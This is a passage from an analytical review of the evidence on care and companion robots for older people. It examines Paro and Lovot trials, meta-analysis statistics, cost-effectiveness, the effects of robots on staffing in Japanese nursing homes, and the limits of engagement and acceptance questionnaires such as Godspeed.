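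| Positive verbal engagement (video) | 3.61 (p = 0.011) | no object | no object |
| Positive behavioural engagement (video) | 6.34 | no object | no object |
| Using the seal to engage with others (video) | 1.22 | no object | no object |
| Pleasure (video) | 0.79 | 1.12 (p = 0.008) | 0.32 |
| Neutral mood (video; lower counts as better) | 0.50 | −3.09 (p = 0.022) | −3.58 (p = 0.002) |
| Anger (video; lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
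| Anxiety or fear (video; lower is better) | −0.99 | −0.28 | 0.71 |
| Sadness (video; lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Reduction in agitation (video; higher is better) | 1.28 | 3.33 (p = 0.008) | 2.05 |
| Agitation (staff ratings; lower is better) | −0.99 | −1.89 | −0.90 |

Paro's robotic functions clearly made residents look at the seal more, a medium-sized effect, and talk somewhat more. Paro was never significantly better than the plush toy for mood or agitation. Its only significant advantages on those outcomes were over usual care, and they were all small.

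The agitation row shows how the comparators fit together. Paro's advantage over usual care is its advantage over the toy plus the toy's advantage over usual care:

3.33 = 1.28 + 2.05

On these estimates, more than half of the benefit came from having something soft to hold and someone to bring it, but the estimates are imprecise. The direct comparison between Paro and the toy found no significant difference, and its 95% confidence interval (−1.66 to 4.21) is too wide to show that the two are equally calming. Only Paro did significantly better than usual care, but that does not show that it is more calming than the toy.

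To within rounding, each of the mood and video agitation figures equals the average of the difference at baseline, before anybody had a seal, and the difference in week 10. This undermines the plush toy's one significant result. Over the half-hour of filming, neutral mood fell by 3.64 more in the toy group than in usual care at baseline, and by 3.53 more in week 10. The toy can hardly have caused a gap that existed before it was introduced. It is also debatable whether less neutral mood is an improvement, since a calm person may look neutral.

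In week 10 alone, Paro's advantage over usual care remained significant for pleasure (2.19) and for the reduction in agitation seen on video (6.05). The toy accounted for an estimated 4.84 of that 6.05.

Staff ratings showed no significant difference between any pair of groups. Both measures may be right, because the videos captured the minutes with the seal, while staff rated a whole fortnight that included only 90 minutes of sessions. A seal could calm a resident while it is in her lap without changing the rest of her week. But many staff left the questionnaire incomplete, and week-10 change scores cover only 209 residents. Moyle and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying forward each resident's last rating, which may have hidden a real difference.

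The result also depends on when it is measured. In week 1, residents with Paro showed more pleasure than those with the plush toy, a significant difference of 5.51, but by week 10 the difference had shrunk to 1.20 and was no longer significant. Residents with Paro also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, this anger seemed to come from a few residents, for example when the seal interrupted what they were doing or somebody took it away. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

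### Which option is better value?

Mervin and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal*, calculated costs for the same residents. Paro cost the provider $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the plush toy $37.26 more. Each one-point reduction in staff-rated agitation, relative to usual care, cost an extra $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the toy. Mervin and colleagues concluded that the toy was marginally better value.

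Those ratios compare each option with usual care, but a manager who has already decided to buy something needs to compare Paro with the toy. The published figures imply a fall of about 3.88 points for Paro and 2.90 for the toy, so the extra cost of each further point from choosing Paro is

(50.47 − 37.26) / (3.88 − 2.90) ≈ $13.50

If the estimates were right, a manager willing to pay $13 per point of reduced agitation should buy the toy seal, and one willing to pay $20 should buy Paro. Neither conclusion is secure, because agitation did not differ significantly between the groups. If neither seal reduced agitation, usual care would be the best value on this measure because it costs least.

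The cost per resident also depends on how many people share a seal. Lincoln Daily News' *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal* puts Paro's Australian price at about A$8,500. At that price, 170 residents would have to share one seal to bring the purchase cost down to A$50 per resident. Homes could buy cheaper, ordinary soft toys, but these might not work as well as the trial's "toy", which was a Paro with its robotic functions disabled and weighed about as much as a newborn baby.

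### The "better than nothing" argument

Suppose a man in a care home sits alone every afternoon. One argument for giving him a robot is that even a poor companion is better than none. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, discusses this argument in her book *Alone Together*. The argument holds only if the man would otherwise have nobody and the robot does him more good than harm.

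In a given quarter of an hour, the alternative to a robot may well be nothing. Moyle and colleagues observed little engagement among residents at baseline and thought that most were probably sitting, walking aimlessly, lying down or asleep. They recommend Paro for periods when staff are busy elsewhere and say it should not replace staff time. Kim and Jeon's review, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), found mostly inconclusive pooled results and also recommends robots only as an addition to human care.

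When the home decides what to buy, however, it has more options. It could spend the money on a toy, an activity or more hours of human care. The purchase may also change how much human time the man gets later. If r is the good the robot does him, h₀ the good he gets from people without it, and h₁ the good he gets from people once the home owns it, then the robot benefits him only if

r + h₁ > h₀

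The argument assumes that h₁ equals h₀. If the home cuts a carer's hours because the robot is there, h₁ falls, and the robot has to make up that loss before it provides any net benefit.

In Japan, care homes cannot easily hire more people instead of buying robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Prefectures that subsidised care robots typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. That would cover about 104 hours of a care worker's pay, but only if the home had applicants to hire. Low pay is one common explanation for the lack of applicants, though, and the government regulates the prices of care. Sparrow's point about having to choose among the options others have left therefore applies to managers as well as residents.

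### Did Japanese nursing homes cut staff?

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston tested what happens to staffing when homes adopt robots. They surveyed Japanese nursing homes about which robots they used and for what tasks. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary from the American think tank ITIF, dates the surveys to early 2020 and 2022.

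Employment and staff retention rose alongside robot adoption, most strongly among non-regular care workers and with robots that monitor residents. Care workers shifted their effort towards tasks involving "human touch". Lee and colleagues also found that homes with robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. But *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, their Cato Institute brief on the same research, reports that mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities, were associated with more falls.

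These associations may not be caused by the robots. Following the same homes over time can account for fixed differences between them, such as location, but not for changes that coincide with buying a robot. For example, a new manager might buy robots and also improve the rotas, and the better rotas might be why staff stay. The surveys also spanned the start of the pandemic, which may have affected homes with and without robots differently.

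Eggleston and colleagues tried to estimate how robots affect staffing, using 2017 survey data on hundreds of homes. As an instrumental variable, they used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, which should affect staffing only by changing how many homes adopt robots. Suppose generous subsidies raised adoption by 10 percentage points and lowered the share of homes struggling to keep staff by 2 points (both numbers are invented). If the subsidies worked only through robots, adopting one would make a home 2/10, or 20 percentage points, less likely to struggle to keep staff.

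With this method, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots made it easier to retain staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. They support the method by showing that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar characteristics beforehand. But the fund that paid for the robots could also pay for other improvements in care. If prefectures that planned more robots also spent the rest of the money differently, some of the effects attributed to robots would come from that spending. The estimates also apply mainly to homes that bought a robot because of the subsidy.

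This evidence counts against the Sparrows' prediction that managers will use robots to cut staff, at least in Japan. It is weaker evidence about other countries, because the Japanese homes were all non-profit, had to meet government staffing ratios and were short of applicants. A home with too few workers and a legal minimum to meet has little room for cuts. A for-profit chain with no staff shortage and no legal minimum might behave differently.

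Staff numbers also do not measure how much time residents spend with staff. In the care homes Wright studied for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the carers were still there, but Paro left them less one-to-one time with residents. Fieldwork can show how a robot takes up a carer's time, which a survey may miss, but it cannot establish how large or common the effect is without comparable homes that lack robots. His observations need not conflict with the survey results, because a monitoring system may save a carer a walk down the corridor at night, whereas Paro needs someone to bring it, clean it and watch over it.

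### Staying at home

For people who live at home, the alternative to a robot may be moving into residential care. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, of Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. A university laboratory is piloting a robot in their apartment. The robot, a wheeled Stretch 4 that sells for nearly $30,000, leads Brian through exercises, reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash when he enters the bathroom.

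The couple could not find enough home care workers, and their second service dog had died. Brenda says the robot has freed her from hours of daily work. Brian says it "kind of set me free almost". Their account is good evidence that they value the robot, but nothing in the story indicates that they would have moved out without it. If they would have stayed anyway, its main benefit is the time and worry it saves them. It also gives Brian more months in his own apartment if he would otherwise have gone into a care home.

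To find out how often a robot prevents a move, researchers would have to follow similar couples with and without a robot. Suppose that within a year, 30 in 100 couples without the robot moved, but only 20 in 100 couples with it did. Preventing one move that year would then take ten robots, which would cost about $300,000 to buy. The same robots might prevent more moves in later years, and families would also save on care-home fees.

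A human carer is also a relevant comparison, because Brenda now leaves Brian with the robot while she shops or plays mahjong. Sajay Arthanat, an occupational therapy professor involved in the project, says its goal is to complement human caregivers, not replace them, according to Good's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back*. But the robot stands in for Brenda during those hours, so the comparison is whether Brian is as safe with it as he would be with her or a paid aide.

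Residential care would provide staff at night and relieve Brenda of much of the work, but it might separate the couple. A trial that counted only months spent at home would count each of those months as a success, even if Brenda was exhausted throughout.

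## What do trials of care robots show when each outcome is taken separately?

A trial of a care robot usually measures several outcomes, and the robot may improve some but not others. For example, it may calm residents without improving their mood or making them less lonely. The broadest recent review of robot trials shows how much the judgment of whether a robot worked depends on which outcome is used.

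### Seven outcomes in one review

Kim and Jeon searched for randomised trials of robots that interact with patients of any age. They found 34 studies, published between 2015 and 2024, with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. Fourteen studies included older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and nine included autistic children. The rest included children in hospital and other adults, such as people recovering from strokes. Almost half of the studies used humanoid robots, and about a third used Paro.

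Some of these 34 published reports describe the same people. Eleven come from only four groups of participants, including four reports on the Australian Paro trial, so the evidence covers about 27 separate groups. Kim and Jeon could pool figures from 20 of the reports, in seven outcome domains, and they counted no group twice in the same domain.

Trials often measure the same construct with different questionnaires, and a point on one is not worth a point on another. The reviewers therefore converted each result into a standardised mean difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

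g = (improvement with the robot − improvement in the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. If agitation falls by six points with a robot and by two with usual care, and the standard deviation is ten, the four-point difference gives a g of 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. In every domain, a positive g favours the robot.

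Each pooled g is an average across trials, reported with two ranges. The 95% confidence interval contains the average effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in another care home or hospital would probably fall, so it is more useful than the average to a manager buying a robot for one home. It is wider than the confidence interval because effects differ from place to place.

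The last column of the table gives the certainty of each result under GRADE, a standard framework for rating how far to trust a body of evidence.

| Outcome domain | Trials (people) | g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
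| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social and communication skills | 5 (151) | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

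The only statistically significant effect was on neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as the agitation, anxiety, delusions and apathy that often accompany dementia. The prediction intervals for all seven outcomes include zero, so a home outside the trials cannot count on a benefit even for these symptoms.

The two intervals for neuropsychiatric symptoms differ because the prediction interval adds the variation between places. The reviewers put that variation (τ²) at 0.088, and their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.158 for the average. With six trials, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, so the prediction interval extends on either side of 0.44 by

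2.57 × √(0.088 + 0.158²) ≈ 0.86

The resulting range includes no effect, but most of it lies above zero. If the model's assumptions hold, the robot would do some good in about seven out of eight new settings. This estimate is based on six trials whose results may be biased.

### How far to trust the one significant result

Kim and Jeon reran the analysis six times, leaving out a different trial each time. The result stayed significant in only one run, and in the other five the p-value rose to between 0.051 and 0.095.

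These checks are only weak evidence against the pooled result. Its p-value of 0.04 is just below the 0.05 threshold, and leaving out any of the six trials discards data, so the p-value could easily rise above 0.05. Without the Australian Paro trial it was 0.051, which is hardly different. The checks do mean that six trials are too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none with much confidence.

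One of the six trials, a 2017 Paro trial by Petersen and colleagues, reports its anxiety results inconsistently. Its table gives the change in anxiety as the later score minus the earlier one, which is 2.5 for residents with the robot and 0.55 for the others. Read literally, this means that residents with the robot became more anxious. The abstract also reports that their scores increased, but the conclusion describes a decrease in anxiety. The reviewers assumed that the positive numbers meant improvement. Leaving the trial out lowers g only to 0.40, though the result is then no longer significant. If the literal reading is correct, the trial should be pooled with the opposite sign, which would lower the average further.

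The number of outcomes also matters. With ten independent outcomes, a robot that had no effect stood about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. For seven, the same calculation gives

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Half of these false positives would make robots look harmful, so the chance of at least one error in the robots' favour is 1 − 0.975⁷, or about 16%. Both figures are rough, and probably too high, because the outcomes are not independent. One trial supplied data to five of the seven pools. A simple and rather strict correction divides the 5% threshold by seven, which would require a p-value below 0.007.

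However, all seven averages favour the robot. If robots had no effect, and the averages were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of zero, this would happen only once in 128 times. Robots may therefore have a small general benefit. But residents and staff know whether there is a robot in the room, and those who expect it to help may rate everything a little more favourably, which would also push all seven averages in the robot's favour.

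### Choices that change the verdict

Kim and Jeon did not name a main domain, but in their certainty ratings they classed quality of life and cognitive function as "critical" and the other five domains as "important". An evaluator who follows that ranking would start with the effects of 0.15 and 0.18, both compatible with no benefit, and treat the significant result as secondary, while one who cares most about distress in dementia would start with the 0.44. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results. Kim and Jeon wrote a protocol before their search but did not register it publicly, so readers have to ask them for it.

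The names of the domains can also mislead. All four trials in the agitation pool are also in the neuropsychiatric pool, and three of them contributed results from the same questionnaire to both. The neuropsychiatric pool adds two trials, including Bradwell and colleagues' four-month trial of Joy for All robot pets, which had the largest effect of the six (1.05). The four trials pooled as "agitation" show no significant benefit, but the six pooled under the broader name do.

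Dividing by the standard deviation puts questionnaires on a common scale, but they still measure different things. The cognition pool combines three general tests of thinking and memory with a test for stroke patients who fail to notice one side of space. The stroke trial found a large effect (1.13), while the other three found no significant difference. The average across all four, 0.18, is a poor guide for either group. The size of g also depends on who takes part. The four-point advantage in the earlier example gives a g of 0.4 when the standard deviation is ten, but 0.8 when the residents are more alike and the standard deviation is five.

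The statistical method also affects which benefits count as significant. In their original submission, the reviewers used the DerSimonian–Laird method, which normally multiplies the standard error by 1.96 however few trials there are. The published version uses the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction, which applies a larger multiplier to small pools because a handful of trials gives only a rough idea of how much effects vary. For the four agitation trials, the multiplier is 3.18, and the published interval of −0.07 to 0.71 implies a standard error of about 0.12. Multiplying that by 1.96 instead would give an interval of 0.08 to 0.56, and the review would have a second significant benefit. This does not reconstruct the original result, because the older method also calculates the standard error differently. The newer method is better for so few trials. It also made positive findings harder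 to obtain, so the change does not suggest that the reviewers were seeking a favorable result.

Finally, the review combines people with very different needs. Every trial of social and communication skills involved autistic children, so a nursing home cannot use that row. The stress and pain pool includes children in an emergency department, healthy children facing a stressful task, autistic children and older people. Among children in the emergency department, the stress hormone cortisol fell much more with the humanoid robot NAO (2.36). Among the healthy children, positive mood dropped more after the stressful task with a robot than without one (−0.52). The pooled average of 0.53, the highest in the table, describes neither group.

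Kim and Jeon combined trials of different types of patients and robots because earlier reviews each covered only one type of patient or one type of robot, and so could not show whether results depend more on the robot or on the patient. But their review also contains too few trials to answer that question, and they call the comparison exploratory.

### When one trial gives two answers

The same difficulty arises within single trials. In a Norwegian trial of Paro by Jøranson and colleagues, as Kim and Jeon summarise it, the robot group did better at follow-up by 5.5 points on agitation (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 11.0) and 3.9 points on depression (0.4 to 7.3). Quality of life did not differ significantly overall, but it did among residents with severe dementia. A maker could truthfully advertise any of these three differences, and a sceptic could truthfully say that the robot did not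 improve residents' quality of life.

Valentí Soler and colleagues' 2015 trial had less favourable results. In the nursing-home part, the robots made no significant difference to the total neuropsychiatric score. In the day-centre part, quality of life was worse with Paro than in the comparison group (−0.27), but this part ran sequentially and was not randomised in the same way. Kim and Jeon at one point also attribute the Norwegian agitation result to this trial, but according to their own list of questionnaires, only Jøranson's team used that agitation scale.

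Sometimes different reviews report different outcomes of the same trial. The CARESSES trial tested robots that adapt their conversation to the cultural background of care-home residents. Kim and Jeon report a large benefit for emotional wellbeing (1.14, interval 0.23 to 2.04). *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the trial among those that found no significant reduction in loneliness. Both can be right, because people may feel happier without feeling less lonely.

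Kim and Jeon's seven domains do not include loneliness, so a care home that wants a robot for lonely residents needs other evidence. Yang and colleagues found nine studies of AI systems, six of which used social robots. Of the nine studies, six reported significant reductions in loneliness, but this count does not show how large the effects were. The studies had 32 participants on average, and three had no comparison group.

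Even loneliness may be too broad an outcome. Baisch and Kolling (2026) studied 29 older adults who used the robot Pleo and concluded in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* that social robots may not address every aspect of loneliness. Positive and negative emotions can also change separately. Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults* describes a four-week trial with 50 pairs of older people and caregivers. Positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 among those who received a robot pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 among those still waiting for one. Negative emotions declined slightly in both groups, with no difference between them. The pets apparently increased positive emotions without reducing negative ones, although the caregivers who rated the emotions knew who had a pet.

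The size of the pleasure effect also depends on how it is calculated. Comparing the groups' changes in score gives 5.2 − (−2.1) = 7.3 points, while comparing only their final scores gives 45.9 − 41.6 = 4.3. The groups started three points apart, and some of the larger figure may come from unusually low and high starting scores moving back towards the average.

### "No effect shown" and "shown to have no effect"

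Six of the seven domains in Kim and Jeon's review showed no significant benefit, but this does not establish that robots fail to help with depression, agitation or quality of life. To show that robots make no worthwhile difference, evaluators would first have to decide what difference is too small to matter, such as anything below 0.2 in either direction. The whole confidence interval would then have to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and none of the seven does. Even the narrowest, for depression, runs from −0.08 to 0.49, which is consistent with either no effect or a benefit close to moderate.

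Most of the trials were too small to find modest benefits. As a rule of thumb, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16/g² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size g. The median study in the review analysed 62 people. With 31 in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or more. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 400 people per group, and more if researchers randomised whole care homes.

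Kim and Jeon count four studies with more than 200 participants, but three cover the same 415 Australians. The fourth tested a robot pet with 220 older people living in the community and found no significant difference in frailty, depression or cognition. A non-significant result from a trial of that size is more informative than one from a trial of 20 people, and it gives some reason to doubt that the pet had large effects on those outcomes.

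### The Singapore Lovot pilot

In April 2026, much more confident publicity appeared for a Singapore study of Lovot, a small wheeled companion robot from the Japanese firm Groove X that responds to people with movement and sounds. Temasek Foundation's *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations* announces "significant improvements" among older people and among children with high support needs after 12 weeks. The foundation helped fund the study, which the social service agency AWWA ran with the Singapore University of Social Sciences.

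AsiaOne reports 117 participants in total, but the 105 seniors and 66 children it lists add up to 171. The foundation also gives 171, so the news site probably swapped two digits.

The missing design details are more serious. The announcement calls the study longitudinal, meaning that it followed participants over time, but mentions no comparison group, effect sizes or primary outcome. It also doesn't make clear whether "significant" means statistically significant or merely large. The organisers planned to present the findings at a festival on ageing that month, but no full report seems to have appeared since.

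Without a comparator, nobody can tell whether the robot caused the improvements. This is especially important for the children, who reportedly became more mobile and readier for school, because children develop over 12 weeks anyway and these children were attending early-intervention centres meant to help them do so. In a randomised trial by Holeva and colleagues, one of those in Kim and Jeon's review, autistic children who worked with a robot improved on a standard rating scale. Results from that group alone could have suggested that the robot was effective, but the comparison group improved about as much.

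The Lovot announcement also names many outcomes. For the seniors alone, it lists quality of life, happiness, acceptance of technology and perceptions of their own health. It does not say whether these were all the outcomes the researchers measured or only the successful ones. The pilot may well have helped people, and one older participant's remark that talking to Lovot made lonely people happy deserves attention. But the announcement is much weaker evidence than the non-significant rows in Kim and Jeon's table, because those rows at least compare people with and without robots.

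Earlier Lovot research has similar weaknesses. *Technology Acceptance of a Social Robot (LOVOT) Among Single Older Adults*, a protocol for a study in Hong Kong and Singapore, lists nine "primary outcome measures", including loneliness, happiness, willingness to pay and even demographic characteristics, which a robot cannot change. With nine primary outcomes, researchers can pick the best result almost as freely as if they had named none. Iwai and colleagues (2026) studied Lovot in a children's hospital and report effect sizes from 0.53 to 2.67. These cannot be compared with the much smaller pooled figures above, because they measure how far the average rating lay from the neutral point on the scale and, as Iwai and colleagues caution, involve no comparison group.

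*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) uses a better design. This registered trial in long-term care has three groups. One spends time with an active Lovot that moves around and initiates contact, another with the same robot sitting still and responding only to touch, and the third continues its regular activities. The still robot serves as a comparison for the active one, as the plush toy did in the Australian trial.

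Buyers may not wait for such results. According to The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*, a separate six-month study with around 70 seniors began at four care centres in early 2026. Each Lovot cost about $14,000, and the study's findings will help determine whether the robots stay.

### Robots that use language models

Most of the six trials behind Kim and Jeon's 0.44 tested robot seals or other robot pets, so the figure may not apply to talking companion robots. The review's trials appeared between 2015 and 2024, and a trial usually takes years to plan, run and publish. They therefore provide little evidence about robots that use recent language models, which can hold far more flexible conversations. A good Lovot trial would not fill this gap either, because Lovot cannot speak.

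Humanoid robots are more likely to talk, but the research on them is limited. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published up to April 2025, only four of which were randomised controlled trials. Thirty-four of the studies had 25 participants or fewer. Of the 55 that reported how long the robot was in use, 30 used it for a week or less.

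Research on robots with language models has mostly examined whether people would accept them. In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) explicitly studied acceptability rather than efficacy, with 17 older people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, participants thought the robot might provide companionship but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact. These findings can help designers, but they do not show whether anyone became less lonely.

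Researchers have sometimes measured benefits over very short periods. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025), participants scored better on short-term wellbeing after talking to a robot for 15 minutes. The result somewhat surprised the researchers, who suggested that novelty might explain it. A 15-minute conversation cannot show what happens once a resident is used to the robot.

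The most encouraging recent result comes from a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. The scoping review reports that changes in social isolation, loneliness and depression differed significantly between the two groups, all favouring the robot group. Participants credited the robot with restoring routine as well as providing company, so conversation may not have been the only cause. Research on Hyodol, another companion robot, found reductions in loneliness and depression among some groups of users that were not statistically significant.

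The label "AI-based" is also too broad to show that a language model helped. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 611 participants, covers computerised memory training and voice assistants as well as companion robots.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial with loneliness as its single primary outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 73 lonely older people living alone in and around Tokyo to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, either immediately or after a wait. The robot passed on messages from human operators and relatives, so the trial tested the robot together with the people who spoke through it. To find out what a language model adds, researchers would have to compare a group whose robot uses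 the model, a group whose robot is the same but uses human operators, and a group without a robot.

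## When do engagement and liking mislead?

Many studies of social robots measure engagement (how much people use the robot or pay attention to it), acceptance (whether they are willing to use it), usability (how easy they find it to use) or liking, and do not measure loneliness, distress or health. Researchers can use any of the first four as a proxy for a benefit, but people can use, accept and like a robot that does them no good.

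### Why researchers measure them

Ratings are quick and inexpensive to collect. In *Empirical Investigation of Factors that Influence Human Presence and Agency* (2021), participants received 100 yen, about one US dollar, for spending 15 to 30 minutes watching a video of a person talking to a remote-controlled robot and rating 30 statements. Testing whether a robot makes people less lonely takes months and requires a comparison group and enough participants to allow for those who fall ill or drop out.

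Ratings also respond to small changes in design, which helps designers choose between two versions of a robot. The review *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) describes a robot that people liked more when it laughed at itself after falling over. A trial measuring loneliness could hardly detect the effect of one laugh. *A Meta-Analysis of User Responses Based on the Godspeed Scales*, which pooled 131 evaluations from 49 studies with 3,556 participants, found that among robots of low to medium human likeness, people responded more positively to the more human-like ones. But the same sensitivity lets a maker raise a robot's score without changing what it does for its users.

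Few people adopt these robots, and an unused robot helps nobody, so developers have another reason to study why people accept or reject them. Hofstede, Askari and colleagues (2025), in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, suggest that current designs may not meet users' needs. They placed robots in older people's homes in three countries for two to six weeks and interviewed the older people, their relatives or friends, and their professional carers.

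Some ratings look like measures of outcomes. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support*, participants talked to a robot and then rated whether it had helped them appreciate aspects of their lives. Their answers show what they believed just after the conversation, which may differ from how they felt about their lives a week later.

### What Godspeed and Almere ask

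The Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, is among the most widely used in research on human–robot interaction. In *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (2023), Bartneck reports translations into 19 languages. Respondents rate the robot between pairs of opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike", normally on a five-point scale. According to *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), the 24 pairs form five scales: anthropomorphism (five pairs), animacy (six), likeability (five), perceived intelligence (five) and perceived safety (three).

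The perceived safety scale measures the respondent's emotional state, such as how calm she feels. A resident may feel calm beside a robot that is about to drop her, so a care home should not treat this score as evidence that the robot is safe.

In 2010, Marcel Heerink and colleagues published the Almere model of why older people accept robots, adapted from an earlier model of why people take up new technology. Respondents say how far they agree with statements about whether the robot is useful, easy to use, enjoyable, sociable and trustworthy, whether it makes them anxious, and whether they intend to use it. Heerink and colleagues tested the model by how well the answers accounted for people's intentions and later use, so even a perfect result would not show that using the robot helped anyone.

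*A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (2026) uses similar items from the same family of models. Visitors to three public spaces rated statements such as "I find the robot to be easy to use" and "Using the robot increases my productivity." The second statement makes sense for office software, but a retired person with a robot companion might struggle to answer it.

### Do the scales measure what their names suggest?

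HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives the Godspeed questionnaire 23% on a checklist for questionnaire development. The developers got credit for defining their constructs but not, for example, for explaining how they came up with the items. A low rating means that evidence is missing and doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

*Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020) describes an earlier analysis of 215 people's responses to the five scales. If the scales measured five different things, answers within each scale should be more closely related to each other than to answers from other scales. This was mostly true of likeability and perceived intelligence. But several anthropomorphism items were more closely related to animacy, and some animacy items to anthropomorphism. These two scales also share an item, and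 they are hard to tell apart.

One of the three safety items, which runs from "quiescent" to "surprised", causes a different problem because its scoring counts surprise as a sign of feeling safe. Scheunemann and colleagues dropped the item, while *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reversed its scoring. It also reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and has a maximum of 1. Alpha ranged from 0.72 for perceived safety to 0.93 for likeability, and reached 0.97 for the five scales and a satisfaction questionnaire combined. Researchers usually welcome high consistency, but here it may mean that people formed one general impression of the robot and answered every question to match. Alpha also rises with the number of questions, so the 0.97 alone doesn't show that they did.

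Scheunemann and colleagues tested whether the scales predict which robot people would choose. They asked 36 people to prod a small rolling robot with a wand in three rounds, with the robot behaving slightly differently each time. After each round, participants completed Godspeed and a second questionnaire that covers warmth and competence. At the end, they said which version they would choose to interact with again.

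Knowing which version a person had rated most likeable removed only about 6% of the uncertainty about which one they chose, and the association was not statistically significant. Warmth ratings removed only about 18% and competence ratings about 14%, though both associations were significant. The likeability analysis includes only 26 people, because the others had no preference or gave tied ratings, so a moderate link remains possible.

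Researchers also use Godspeed selectively. *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Zimmerman and colleagues that studies vary widely in how they use the questionnaire and often omit some of its scales. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) lists only the anthropomorphism items, with a six-point scale instead of a five-point one. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) uses a handful of items, such as how friendly, intelligent and safe the robot seemed.

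Researchers can reasonably leave out a scale that is irrelevant to their question. But if they choose the scales after seeing the data, readers face the same problem as with a trial that named no primary outcome. Using different versions of a questionnaire also makes scores hard to compare between studies. Even among 18 studies of one robot model, the humanoid NAO, *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Weiss and Bartneck, 2015) found contradictory results about how the robot's behaviour and task affected ratings.

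Counting what people do avoids some of these problems but creates others. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) lists a conversation's duration and number of turns as common measures of its quality. It also describes a robot that repeatedly failed to recognise its developers' names. The developers laughed at first and kept trying different pronunciations, then grew frustrated, but each attempt would have added to the number of turns. Another robot recommended a wine to a supermarket customer but could not say where to find it. A log would show a completed recommendation, even though the customer ignored the advice and picked a different bottle.

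### How often do studies measure anything else?

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots that encourage people to exercise, eat better, take medicine or make similar changes. Some studies used several kinds of measure, so the counts in the table add up to more than 39.

| What the researchers measured | Studies | Example |
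|---|---|---|
| Motivation, from people's own reports | 20 | One question about feeling more motivated |
| Behaviour, from sensors | 13 | Movement recorded by an accelerometer |
| Behaviour, coded from video | 12 | Time spent exercising |
| Behaviour, from people's own reports | 8 | A diary of snacks and drinks |
| Behaviour, observed during the session | 4 | How much water someone drank |
| The body's condition or response | 4 | Heart rate or, in one study, body mass index |

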